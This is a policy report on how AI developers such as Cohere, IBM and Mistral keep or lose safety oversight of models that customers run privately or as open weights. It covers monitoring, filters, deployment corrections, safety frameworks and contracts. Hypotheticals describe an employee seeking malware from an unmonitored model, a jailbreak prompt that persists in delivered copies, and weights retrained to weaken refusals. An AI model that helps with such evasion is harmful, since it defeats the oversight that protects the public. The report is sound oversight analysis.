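# Developer safety oversight when AI models run on customer-controlled infrastructure

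## What does a developer lose when the customer runs the model?

A trained large language model is a file of numbers called the model weights. To use the model, someone loads the weights onto suitable processors and sends in text (the prompt), and the processors compute a reply (the output). This is called inference. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough hardware can run inference without the developer's help. Most users never have a copy and instead reach the model through servers run by the developer, an arrangement called hosted access. They usually connect through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another over a network.

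Some customers in finance, healthcare and government want to run the model on their own machines. Several developers, including Cohere, IBM and Mistral, sell models on those terms. In a private deployment, the developer delivers a model under contract to a known customer, who runs it on infrastructure the customer controls. With an open-weight model, by contrast, the developer publishes the weights, anyone may download them subject to a licence, and the developer has no list of who holds a copy.

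Where a model runs matters for safety because, after release, developers do much of their work against misuse on their own servers, where they read logs, tighten filters and close accounts. When someone else owns the server, the developer has to ask the owner to cooperate.

### The forms of deployment

Cohere's *Deployment Options* lists four ways to deploy its models: the company's own platform, cloud AI services, private deployment in a cloud, and private deployment on the customer's premises. The full range also includes dedicated instances, fully disconnected servers and open weights.

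A developer has the most control when the model runs on its own platform. Cohere tells enterprise customers, in data commitments last updated in December 2025, that it logs and monitors use of its platform for breaches of its usage policy, which lists forbidden uses and binds every customer. Its safety and security staff may read prompts and outputs when they detect possible misuse. Cohere deletes the logs after 30 days unless a law, a contract or a suspected violation requires it to keep them longer. However, it allows "zero data retention" for enterprise customers only if they make additional commitments about their use. Under this arrangement, Cohere logs no prompts or outputs and says it cannot monitor for abuse in the same way.

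A dedicated instance is a set of servers that the developer runs for one customer alone. Cohere's *Standard Vault Overview* describes one that Cohere maintains, updates and scales. Cohere also sells an encrypted version with remote attestation (cryptographic proof that approved software is running on approved hardware) and hardware protection for data in use. This presumably lets Cohere's staff see less, although Cohere still operates the service.

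On a third-party cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, a cloud company runs the model and sells access to it. The developer gives the model to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which copies it into accounts owned by its Bedrock team. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers have no access to these accounts and so cannot see logs, prompts or outputs. AWS has that access instead, and what it does with it varies by model. AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS retains nothing that customers send to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, while Claude Fable 5 is available only to customers who let AWS keep their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and review them. Anthropic makes this human review a condition of access, so it still has some say over whether anyone looks at the traffic, even though it cannot see the traffic itself.

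The next form is the virtual private cloud (VPC), an isolated part of a public cloud that the customer administers. The processors may be in Amazon's buildings, as with Bedrock, but the customer runs the model instead of AWS. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview*, the customer manages the infrastructure with Cohere's guidance and installs the model as a set of software containers. Cohere receives no prompts, outputs or logs. If the commercial agreement provides for it, Cohere may receive usage data, such as how often people use the model and how many tokens (fragments of words) they send in. Token counts can show a sudden jump in use, but not what anyone asked.

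An on-premises deployment runs the same software on hardware that the customer owns. An air-gapped deployment also has no network connection to anyone outside, including the developer. Cohere advertises that customers can fully isolate its private deployments from the network. The developer then also stops receiving usage data unless somebody carries it out on a disk, and updates have to be brought in the same way.

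The table compares the seven forms on six powers a developer might want after release. "Depends" means the answer varies with the product or the contract.

| Form | See prompts and outputs | Know the user | Filter | Update | Suspend a user | Retire the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Yes; depends under zero retention | The account, seldom the person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
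| Dedicated instance run by the developer | Depends on encryption and terms | The customer | Depends | Yes | The customer, yes; one employee, depends | Yes, within the contract |
| Third-party cloud platform | No on Bedrock; the host sometimes can | Depends; the host knows the account | Depends; the host operates the filter | Depends; the host installs the new version | The host can | Depends on the agreement with the host |
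| Customer VPC | No | The customer, not its staff | Only filters delivered with the model | Only if the customer installs it | Only the customer can | Depends on the contract and any technical lock |
| On-premises | No | The customer, not its staff | Only filters delivered with the model | Only if the customer installs it | Only the customer can | Depends on the contract and any technical lock |
| Air-gapped | No | The customer, not its staff | Only filters delivered with the model | Only if someone carries it in | Only the customer can | Depends on the contract and any technical lock |
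| Open weights | No | No | Only filters published with the model, which any user can leave out | New versions only; old copies remain | No | No |

The developer loses its powers in stages. On Bedrock it can no longer see the prompts, but a professional host still runs the model and can cut off access. From the VPC onwards, there is no outside host. An air gap removes few further formal powers, but it makes every correction slower. In all three private forms, unlike with open weights, the developer knows whom to contact, which matters a good deal in practice.

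### A bank employee asks for malware

Suppose a bank employee asks the bank's internal assistant every evening for a program that steals passwords. The assistant sends each request to a developer's hosted API.

The first barrier is the model itself, whose training may lead it to refuse a request. The developer can also run a classifier on its servers that blocks the request or the reply within seconds. If an exchange gets past both, it is still in the logs, where monitoring can pick up a pattern of similar requests over two weeks. A human reviewer comes later, but Cohere publishes no deadline for such reviews in its data commitments. Cohere does say that it deletes logs after 30 days, so an employee who makes such a request once every two months, and whom no classifier flags, would leave no pattern for a reviewer to find.

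Cohere's log data include details such as an organisation's ID and the date of an action. Its staff would see that the requests came from the bank, but the employee's name would probably appear only in the bank's records. Cohere could suspend the bank's access immediately, which would also stop colleagues doing honest work, or it could ask the bank who sent the requests.

If the bank used Bedrock instead, AWS would be the one to notice a possible violation. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated systems may detect one, and AWS may then email the address on the customer's account to ask for an explanation. It may suspend access if the customer breaks the terms or doesn't reply. For Claude Fable 5, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks outside the live exchange, and its staff may review what a classifier flags. AWS gives no timetable for any of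 these steps either.

If the same model runs on an air-gapped server in the bank's own building, the refusal training comes with the weights, so the first barrier is still there unless somebody at the bank retrains the model and weakens it. A classifier is there too if the developer supplied one and the bank left it on. Because no signal leaves the building, only the bank can notice misuse, and only if it records prompts and a person or an automated alert checks the records. A bank that does this well could act faster than any developer, because it can match a login to a person and close the account within minutes. A bank that keeps no records may learn nothing until the malware turns up somewhere. The worst case is an employee who administers the server and can erase the logs. The developer finds out if the bank chooses to report the misuse, and can then do no more than its contract allows.

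Faults discovered long after delivery are in some ways harder to deal with than a misbehaving employee, whom the employer has both the means and the motive to catch. Suppose researchers find, six months after delivery, a prompt that reliably gets the model to write working malware. The developer can change the filter on its own service for every customer the same day. The bank's air-gapped copy keeps the fault until the bank accepts an update and installs it. If the model were open-weight, the developer could publish a corrected version but could not know who had switched to it.

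### Control after release as a safety measure

The idea that a developer should keep hold of its model for safety, and not only to charge for it, is fairly recent. Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford named the idea and argued for it in *Structured Access* (2022). Until then, much of the discussion had concerned "publication norms", meaning which research results, code and models a laboratory ought to release. Shevlane pointed out that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use without having the file. A developer can therefore let people use the tool while keeping the information. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through a web interface and an API.

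Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, and others are procedural, such as vetting customers before they get an account. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. Use controls don't last without them, because a user who holds the weights can retrain the model to do what the developer had prevented.

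Shevlane saw two further problems with handing over information. The donor cannot take it back, which is serious when nobody can forecast well how people will use a new technology, and recipients can pass it on. The first problem applies almost as fully to private deployment as to open weights, because without a technical lock, a customer's copy works for as long as the customer wants. The second is milder, since a bank under contract has more reason to guard the file than an anonymous downloader does. Private deployment differs most from Shevlane's scheme on modification. He mentions methods for making a model on a user's hardware resistant to fine-tuning (further training on new data), whereas Cohere includes a fine-tuning framework in the software it delivers and lists customisation among the benefits.

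He claimed that the cloud offers more places to put controls than a local copy does, and lets the developer change them later. That claim rests on how software works, which has not changed since 2022. He did not claim that local copies rule out structured access, since a developer can build restrictions into software that runs on the user's machine.

A year later O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, turned the idea into an emergency plan. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, they began from the premise that tests before release will miss some dangers. A test may fail to find an ability that the model already has. Other abilities may appear only afterwards, when users connect the model to new tools or find better ways of prompting it. For such cases they proposed five kinds of correction:

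- blocking particular users or groups
- limiting how often anyone can use the model
- restricting capabilities or features, for instance by filtering outputs
- prohibiting certain uses
- shutting the model down

Their hypothetical scenario shows how much the plan relies on hosting. A company raises its hourly prompt limit, and users find that they can now build agents that work through long tasks on their own. Journalists then report that such agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services. It spends several months identifying those responsible and adding restrictions before it raises the limit again. If the company had delivered the weights to customers, it could not have restored the limit. Of the five corrections, the ban on certain uses works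 best after a private delivery because the developer can write it into the contract, although it can no longer check whether anyone obeys it. The developer would have to ask the customer to make the other four.

O'Brien and colleagues accordingly limit their proposal to models offered through interfaces where the developer "or another upstream party" controls access, which would include a host like AWS. They exclude open-source models, for which they call the restrictions "largely unenforceable". Private deployments also fall outside the proposal, since the customer controls access, but two of its recommendations still apply to them. They advise developers to take care when a partner has access to the weights, and to establish in advance, in their contracts, that they may apply corrections.

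### Why customers want the opposite

Many customers pay for a deployment in which the developer cannot see their prompts and outputs, which a safety researcher counts as a loss. Cohere's *Deployment options* recommends private deployment for highly regulated industries, strict data residency needs (rules on where data may be stored) and highly sensitive data. Cohere also tells customers that a private deployment requires no data-processing agreement, because Cohere will not receive any prompts or outputs. That reasoning would no longer hold if Cohere began to monitor prompts for misuse.

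A dispute in June 2026 showed how the two aims can conflict. When Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock, customers had to agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic to use it, and to accept 30-day retention and human review. Anthropic said the retention would help catch new attacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The security analysts at Securosis replied that regulated firms and European organisations used Bedrock because the developer never saw their data. They argued that the new terms made Anthropic one more company handling that data, so customers would have to amend agreements and reconsider their legal basis. They added that the data would come within reach of the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies. AWS and Anthropic also gave different accounts of where the retained data would be stored. AWS, which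 customers already trusted, now states that it carries out the review itself and does not share content with developers.

Besides confidentiality, customers who depend on a model want protection against losing it. A developer that can retire a model in an emergency can also retire it in a commercial dispute or because its government orders it to. The industry uses "sovereign AI" to mean systems that a country or company can run under its own control, and Cohere has built its business around it. dpa's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* describes Cohere's technology as designed to work independently of the large American data-centre operators, including in fully isolated environments. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, pitches it in terms of control in the quotation that ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI* uses in its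 headline.

Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access would concentrate power in technology companies, and answered that other bodies could make the decisions on access, or governments could regulate them. That partly addresses the concerns of a customer who distrusts the supplier. It does much less for one who fears a foreign government, because that customer hopes to avoid a regulator with the authority to shut off the model.

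### The size of the business

The best-known figure comes from Cohere itself. Wang (2025), in *AI firm Cohere doubles annualized revenue to $100 million on enterprise focus*, reported for Reuters that roughly 85% of Cohere's business came from private deployments, according to the company, with margins reaching 80%. The same report put annualised revenue at $100 million, on the word of one person familiar with the matter. If "business" means revenue, private deployments were bringing in about $85 million a year. That was small next to Cohere's own hopes. In BetaKit's *Cohere revenue reports paint mixed picture of growth* there is an account, taken from the news site The Information, of a 2023 pitch deck that forecast $444.3 million in annualised revenue by December 2024. (The Information calculated that Cohere had fallen 85% short of its projections, an unrelated figure that is easy to confuse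 with the share of private deployments.)

Cohere has grown quickly since. BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* cites a CNBC report that annual recurring revenue reached about $240 million in 2025, on which Cohere declined to comment. In an October 2026 press release, Cohere (2026) claimed that its recurring revenue had grown 165% in the year to the end of September and that it had 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year before. It was then raising up to 7 billion Canadian dollars at a valuation of 35.7 billion. The 85% share predates most of this growth, so it is weak evidence of the present mix. The number of customers may matter more for oversight, because a developer can know 300 organisations by name and negotiate with each of them, but cannot do so with everyone who downloads an open-weight model.

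Governments have also taken an interest. In April 2026 Cohere announced a plan to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German developer that specialises in language models for governments and regulated industries. On 16 September it announced that the two had signed a definitive agreement, subject to regulatory approval. The combined company would have more than 1,000 employees and headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. ITPro values it at around $20 billion. By November the merger was in its final stages, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026).

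The dpa-AFX report *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* (2026) describes Cohere's deal with Aleph Alpha as effectively a takeover. The German government plans to buy a stake in Cohere for a symbolic euro, with special rights meant to secure digital sovereignty. The commitments listed in return concern German competitiveness, jobs, research and investment. Cohere is to develop products for public administration, finance, defence, energy, telecommunications and health care. The German retail group Schwarz, the lead investor in Cohere's October funding round, wants to offer Cohere's models on its own cloud, Stackit. Some of these customers would then have a European company hosting the models, as AWS does on Bedrock.

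## What do Cohere, IBM and Mistral promise about models they do not host?

Cohere, IBM, Mistral and thirteen other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. This was more than two years before Cohere signed its agreement with Aleph Alpha. Under these voluntary commitments, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A framework sets out the company's own rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. These frameworks are the obvious place to look for a developer's promises about models that run on somebody else's servers.

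### The promise made in Seoul

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. They also agreed to check whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is to doing so, explain how they chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A company may define a threshold by what the model can do (a capability threshold), by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the deployment context.

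The companies also promised to explain which safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds, such as changing how a system behaves and strong security for unreleased model weights. If a model reaches a threshold, the company may develop it further and deploy it only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government repeated that pledge in its press release.

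The text does not distinguish between models that a developer hosts and models that it delivers to a customer, and it uses "deploy" for both. Under its most relevant line, on risk assessment, companies should consider the context in which they deploy a model and how well their safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. On a plain reading, a developer that relies on closing abusive accounts should consider whether that safeguard still works after the model is delivered to a customer. But no signatory has to publish a separate assessment for models it delivers.

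The omission matters most for the promise to stop. A developer that hosts a model can reverse its decision to deploy at any time. With a private deployment, it decides once, at delivery, and a later decision not to deploy doesn't affect the copies that customers already hold. The signatories also promise to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights, but it is unclear whether a closed model still counts as "unreleased" when a bank has a copy on its own server. An open-weight model clearly does not, since the developer has released the weights to everyone.

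The Seoul commitments also apply only to "frontier" AI, which the signatories defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer with less advanced models could argue that the commitments don't cover them. Cohere and IBM still linked the documents they published in early 2025 to the commitments.

The signatories varied a great deal in what they then published. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks, including Cohere's, in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). IBM appears only in a footnote, as a company that had published a "similar" document, and Mistral is not on the list.

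### Cohere: monitoring where it can see

Cohere published version 1.0 of its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework in February 2025. Cohere (2025) announced it as part of the commitments made in Seoul and said it would focus on risks that are "known, measured, or observable". Cohere is unusually direct about private deployment, stating in the framework's introduction that it "has no access to customer data or computing environments" where customers run its models on their own premises or in their own virtual private cloud (VPC).

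Where Cohere has "direct visibility" into the use of its models, it watches for malicious attempts to obtain harmful outputs and revokes the access of accounts that abuse its systems. Where customers deploy its models privately or on a third-party platform, Cohere works with them to ensure that they "understand and recognize their responsibility for implementing appropriate monitoring controls".

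For private customers, Cohere promises to explain who is responsible, but not to check whether the customer has set up any monitoring. It also does not define "appropriate". A bank whose staff review alerts every morning would meet the description, but as worded, a bank that keeps a list of logins and never looks at it might too. The framework has no procedure for private customers to report misuse to Cohere.

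Zero data retention also limits Cohere's direct visibility on its own platform. Cohere treats private deployments and third-party platforms alike, but the difference matters for safety because AWS can intervene on Bedrock, while a private deployment has no outside host to do so.

Cohere's marketing page *Industry-leading AI security and data protection* makes the same distinction between the company's own platform, which it monitors continuously, and private or third-party deployments, to which it has no access. One passage in the framework seems to conflict with this, because it says Cohere continuously monitors and secures "customer and partner deployments" as well as its internal systems. Cohere can hardly monitor deployments it has no access to, so the passage presumably refers to deployments that Cohere operates, or to the security of the software it ships.

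### Cohere's estimate of the risk

Cohere rates four examples of harm by likelihood and severity, and two of the likelihood ratings depend on customers' controls. It considers discriminatory summaries of job applications, produced from data in a company's virtual private cloud, both likely and severe. It rates insecure code written for developers on on-premises servers as medium to high in both likelihood and severity. It rates malware and stories involving child sexual abuse as high or very high in severity, but "low in enterprise contexts" in likelihood because companies typically control what staff may do with internal systems.

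That is probably right about most large employers, whose staff know that somebody may read what they type at work. But Cohere cannot observe those controls in a private deployment, so its low estimate depends on safeguards it has left to the customer. If the controls are missing or nobody looks at the alerts, the bank employee can keep asking for a password stealer every evening. Cohere also acknowledges that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. A private customer could build a public chatbot on its copy, and nothing in the framework obliges it to tell Cohere.

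Cohere may supply some safeguards with the model. For the deployment stage it lists blocklists, custom classifiers, human review, and filters against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads). It does not specify which of these a customer with a private deployment receives, but Cohere's own staff cannot do the review if no data leave the customer's infrastructure. Customers can also choose between "Safety Modes", and Cohere tests whether its models keep to the chosen mode. The strict mode prohibits profanity, explicit content and violence, which might suit an assistant for a large workforce. The contextual mode permits more, for instance for a teacher who needs material on violent historical events.

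### What Cohere checks before it lets a model go

Cohere can do little about a private copy after delivery, so its tests before delivery matter more. Its most concrete promise to private customers is about the containers, the software packages in which the model arrives. Before a major release, an independent firm runs a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, on the containers and models. Cohere also issues security fixes for the containers and supplies updated ones when customers find vulnerabilities. These measures protect the customer from intruders, but a penetration test would not normally show whether the model will help an authorised employee write malware.

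Cohere tests for harmful outputs in a separate round of evaluations shortly before launch, which covers both performance and safety. Its Chief Scientist makes the final decision on release, under authority delegated by the chief executive. Cohere considers a model safe and secure to launch when its tests show "no significant regressions" from versions it has already launched, and calls this its "bright line".

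Comparing a new model with the previous one is a good way to find safeguards that have got worse, but it can easily miss a dangerous ability that no earlier model had, because there may be no earlier result to compare. Suppose the previous model refused 95% of requests for malware in Cohere's evaluations. If the new one refused only 80%, Cohere would easily see the fall and would have to correct it before launch. If the new one also refused 95% but wrote far more effective malware in the remaining cases, it would pass unless Cohere measured how good the malware was.

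The test also sets no absolute standard, so it relies on the earlier models having been acceptable, and Cohere does not define "significant". If Cohere tolerated a fall of one percentage point at each release, the refusal rate could fall from 95% to 85% over ten releases. Comparing each new model with all earlier versions would catch this decline, but Cohere's wording allows either that or a comparison with only the most recent one. The framework has no stricter launch test for models that will leave Cohere's servers, even though mistakes in those models are harder to fix.

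Cohere's evaluations grow over time and can incorporate faults found in red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These exercises may include outside bodies such as NIST, the American standards agency, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. In one exercise, testers changed the wording of safety instructions to see whether the model still followed them. Cohere turned the results into a robustness evaluation and ran it on later versions.

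Customers may add their own tests before they launch a product built on a Cohere model, and Cohere helps with extra evaluations on request. Cohere says the judgement of whether a model is acceptable "must be adapted to the customer context", including needs that emerge after deployment. This makes sense for a hospital or a bank, which knows its own data, staff and regulators much better than Cohere does. But customers have less incentive to test for harms that would fall mostly on other people. A bank has good reason to test whether the model leaks account details, but much less reason to test whether it could help someone attack a power station.

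Cohere has not set thresholds for catastrophic harm, which it considers premature given the state of the research. METR found only three of the nine elements it looked for in Cohere's framework: security for model weights, accountability and a process for updates. Of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed, only Nvidia's had as few. Cohere's lacked capability thresholds and any conditions for halting deployment or development, both of which the signatories had promised in Seoul. It was also the only framework in which METR found no deployment mitigations. Cohere does have blocklists and classifiers, but METR counted only measures against the misuse of dangerous capabilities, and Cohere probably got no credit because it ties its filters to everyday harms.

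Many other developers' safety frameworks are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found that a company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Its main criticism was that outsiders could not predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised. Cohere's promise of "appropriate monitoring controls" has the same weakness, and in a private deployment even Cohere may be unable to tell whether the promise has been kept.

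Cohere promised to update the framework as practice developed. In March 2026, its security page still described the document as the "first published version", which suggests that Cohere had not replaced it in the thirteen months since publication. This evidence is not strong, because the page may have been out of date.

### IBM: tools for the customer

IBM responded to the Seoul commitments with *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), a post it published in its newsroom on 7 February 2025, shortly before the French summit. IBM describes its principles, its ethics governance and its work with outside bodies, and states that its approach "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". The post contains no capability thresholds, no conditions under which IBM would withhold a model, and no distinction between models that IBM hosts and models that customers run. It therefore falls well short of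 the commitments IBM signed, which included thresholds and a process for stopping.

The most practical document IBM points to is the October 2024 Responsible Use Guide for Granite, its family of language models. The guide covers four stages of work: preparing data, training and aligning the model, evaluating it and screening for vulnerabilities, and improving it through continuous feedback. IBM can complete the first three stages before anyone receives the model, so those stages offer the same protection wherever the model runs. But IBM gets feedback from a hospital that runs Granite on its own machines only if the hospital sends it.

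IBM publishes its Granite models as open weights. Companies can also get them through watsonx, IBM's commercial AI platform, either as a hosted service or as software to run on their own infrastructure. IBM therefore knows who its watsonx customers are, but not everyone who downloads Granite.

In both cases, IBM mostly provides tools after delivery. In the February post, it mentions a family of guard models, separate classifiers that detect risks in prompts and responses, which it has released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. (IBM calls them Granite Guardium in the post, apparently a slip for Granite Guardian.) It also sells watsonx.governance, which it says lets a company catalogue its models, agents and applications, require approval before staff reuse them, and run assessments that leave a record for auditors.

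At the bank, such a catalogue would show who approved the internal assistant and for what purpose. To detect the employee asking for malware, the bank would also need something that examines prompts, such as a guard model, and someone to act on the alerts. IBM supplies some of these parts, but the customer has to assemble and run them. IBM says its Responsible Technology Board provides standards for how IBM itself develops and deploys AI, which is different from supervising what a customer does with it.

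IBM also argues for giving up control. It says that open models attract more scrutiny, so people are more likely to find and patch vulnerabilities. The argument is fair for finding vulnerabilities but weaker for fixing them, because a patch protects only those who install it.

### Mistral: the protections stay with the API

Searches on 4 December 2026 found no safety framework from Mistral of the kind it promised in Seoul. A second-hand table lists a minimal framework for Mistral, but the searches found no matching document from the company.

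In February 2025, the campaign group The Midas Project had already named Mistral among the companies that did not keep every part of the promise, in a press release reposted in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). This alone does not show that Mistral had published nothing, because the group also named Meta, which has a framework on METR's list.

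Mistral publishes documentation for individual models. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0* lists the model as a "General Purpose AI Model" (a category in EU law), released on 2 December 2025 and active with no retirement date. The page contains no thresholds and no monitoring rules.

Mistral's position on self-hosting is clearest in press coverage of Mistral Large 4, its latest flagship. Before the launch, Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported that Mistral would monitor access through its API and automatically block malicious requests. After Mistral released the weights, *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that the company had warned users that the API's safeguards do not automatically carry over to a self-hosted copy, so teams that run the model locally have to build their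 own. Mistral also published results on how often the model refuses malicious requests, a protection that self-hosted copies do retain.

Mistral's rule is in practice close to Cohere's, since each company monitors the models it hosts and tells everyone else to do their own monitoring. Mistral has widened the gap between hosted and self-hosted use by adding protections to its hosted service. In March 2026, according to its documentation, Mistral AI released a new moderation model and let API customers attach custom guardrails to an agent or to a single request. Four days later, Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) announced the release of a model under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone who runs that model independently has to supply their own equivalent of the API guardrails.

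Mistral's model cards, the technical summaries that accompany its models, may make the same division, though the evidence is thin. In *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, interprets the card for Mistral Medium 3.5 as placing the main responsibility for safety measures on the organisations that deploy the model. But ConductAtlas notes that it paraphrased the wording and inferred the division partly from what such cards usually contain. Nvidia, which distributes Mistral Large 3 in a container, tells users more directly that they are responsible for "implementing guardrails as well as other safety mechanisms" before deployment, but those are Nvidia's terms and do not bind Mistral.

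Mistral's usage policy forbids customers from creating malware or bypassing its safety filters, according to an extract published by ConductAtlas. However, a ban on bypassing filters has little effect when the person running the model has never installed any.

Mistral goes further than Cohere or IBM in presenting its lack of control as an advantage. Its vice-president Pierre Stock told Journal du Net that open weights guarantee that nobody can ever cut off access to the model, since copies will exist all over the internet. Co-founder Guillaume Lample said that customers get a model they own and can use without limit. In ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral tells security teams that they can run the model under their own policies instead of accepting a provider's restrictions. Mistral is therefore advertising that it cannot shut down its open models, although shutdown was one of the five emergency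 corrections that O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to keep.

Mistral can at least contact a company that buys a private deployment. But if the same weights are free to download, a customer in a dispute with Mistral could switch to a public copy and keep using the model under the open licence. Cohere has more leverage over a private customer with a closed model, because there is no lawful public copy to switch to.

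### Who does what

The table compares the three companies' hosted, private and open-weight products. "Not stated" means that the safety documents discussed above do not assign the task to anyone, although an individual contract may. Where a company has not addressed the point, the last column reflects who runs the servers.

| Product | Evaluates the model | Monitors use | Responds to incidents | Can stop use |
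|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, own platform | Cohere, before and after launch | Cohere, with less visibility under zero data retention | Cohere | Cohere, by revoking access |
| Cohere, private deployment | Cohere before launch; the customer can add tests | The customer | Misuse: not stated. Security faults: Cohere supplies updated containers | The customer |
| IBM, hosted watsonx | IBM, for its Granite models | Not stated | Not stated | IBM |
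| IBM, private watsonx | IBM, for its Granite models | Not stated; IBM sells the customer tools for governance | Not stated | The customer |
| IBM, Granite open weights | IBM before release | Not stated; IBM publishes guard models | Not stated | Whoever runs the copy |
| Mistral, own API | Mistral | Mistral | Mistral, which blocks malicious requests to Large 4 | Mistral |
| Mistral, private deployment | Mistral before release | The customer, who must add its own safeguards | Not stated | The customer |
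| Mistral, open weights | Mistral before release | Whoever runs the copy | Not stated | Whoever runs the copy |

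## What can a contract do when the developer cannot see the use?

A private customer signs a contract with the developer or a reseller, while someone who downloads an open-weight model only accepts a licence. Either document can forbid harmful uses, but the developer also needs a way to detect a breach and respond to it.

### Forbidden uses

Cohere's *Usage Policy*, last updated in November 2024, applies to all of Cohere's products, including its models and software. It forbids malware, phishing, weapons production, fake reviews, political propaganda and automated decisions about people's jobs, housing or insurance. Customers may not disable safety features, and they must hold the users of any application they build to similar rules. The bank employee who asks for a password stealer therefore breaks Cohere's rules whether the model runs on an air-gapped server or on Cohere's own platform.

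Mistral bans a similar range of uses, but only where it can see them. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) does not apply to products on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, or to open-source models. ConductAtlas' *Scope Exclusion for Non-Platform Deployments* reports the same exclusion in the May 2026 version. If Mistral also kept it in the June version, which ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* tracks, the ban on malware does not cover the bank's own server.

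Mistral still places some limits on its private customers. Its *Partner-served deployment terms* (Mistral AI, 2026) forbid customers who buy through a cloud provider or a reseller to break the law, violate other people's rights or breach "any of our policies". The last rule adds little, because the usage policy excludes these customers' deployments. Making a password stealer would still breach the terms wherever it is illegal. The exclusion matters more for harmful but lawful uses, which in many countries include misleading political content. Cohere forbids such content on private servers, but Mistral apparently does not. However, Mistral's terms for products on customer infrastructure (Mistral AI, 2026) require customers to follow the usage policy when they use models that generate speech or clone voices.

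Cohere forbids customers to disable safety features, whereas Mistral's partner terms make a customer who deactivates an output filter solely responsible for what the model then produces. The same terms forbid customers to bypass "security or moderation mechanisms", so presumably Mistral regards only some filters as optional. They also forbid vulnerability and penetration testing. If that includes attempts to make the model misbehave, Mistral has banned a useful safety check by the only organisation able to watch the model in use. Cohere allows such research if it gives specific permission or the work follows its disclosure policy.

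Open-weight licences generally impose fewer conditions. IBM releases Granite under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that permits any use and whose copyright permission is irrevocable. Someone who writes malware with Granite may commit a crime but does not break the licence. heise online's *Mistral 3* reports the same licence for the four models of the Mistral 3 family. The larger Mistral Large 4 uses a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. According to the Austrian site News.at, anyone may retrain the model and use it commercially, but a company needs a separate licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. This restriction protects Mistral's revenue, and Mistral can enforce it fairly easily because a company selling a public service has to advertise it.

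Some developers try to bind people who download their weights. The *C4AI Acceptable Use Policy*, from Cohere's research lab, forbids phishing, deepfakes and synthetic data made for commercial purposes. Mistral AI's research licence continues to apply when one user passes a model to another. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Use Categories* quotes Mistral's model card for Medium 3.5 as prohibiting malicious code and weapons development, and claims that the ban covers people who run the open weights. That claim is hard to reconcile with the exclusion in Mistral's usage policy. Even if ConductAtlas is right, Mistral would have to find out who had broken the rule before it could enforce it.

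### Reports and audits

Mistral's private customers mainly have to report matters that affect Mistral's revenue and intellectual property. If a subscription limits the number of seats, pages or nodes, the customer sends Mistral a count every quarter. If somebody gains unauthorised access to the model or its weights, the customer must tell Mistral immediately and give the time, the product affected and the measures taken. Neither the terms for customer infrastructure nor the partner terms contain a general duty to report misuse by an authorised employee. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) require customers on Mistral's own platform to report prohibited content promptly.

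The same document has stricter rules for systemic-risk models, the general-purpose models that face the heaviest duties under the EU AI Act. The customer must notify Mistral within 48 hours of learning of a serious incident, which broadly means death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. The customer must also give Mistral relevant information on request and cooperate on safety measures. Mistral may withdraw such a model if it reasonably decides that the risk has become unacceptable.

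These rules apply to private deployments because Mistral incorporates them into its terms for customer infrastructure. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Additional Product Terms* also describes the 48-hour deadline. The deadline may apply to few models, or to none, since News.at found that Mistral's documents do not show how the company classifies Large 4. It also would not cover the bank employee's request unless the malware had already done serious harm. Customers agree not to report a serious incident involving a Mistral product to the authorities themselves unless the law requires it, so the authorities might learn of the incident late if Mistral were slow to pass a report on.

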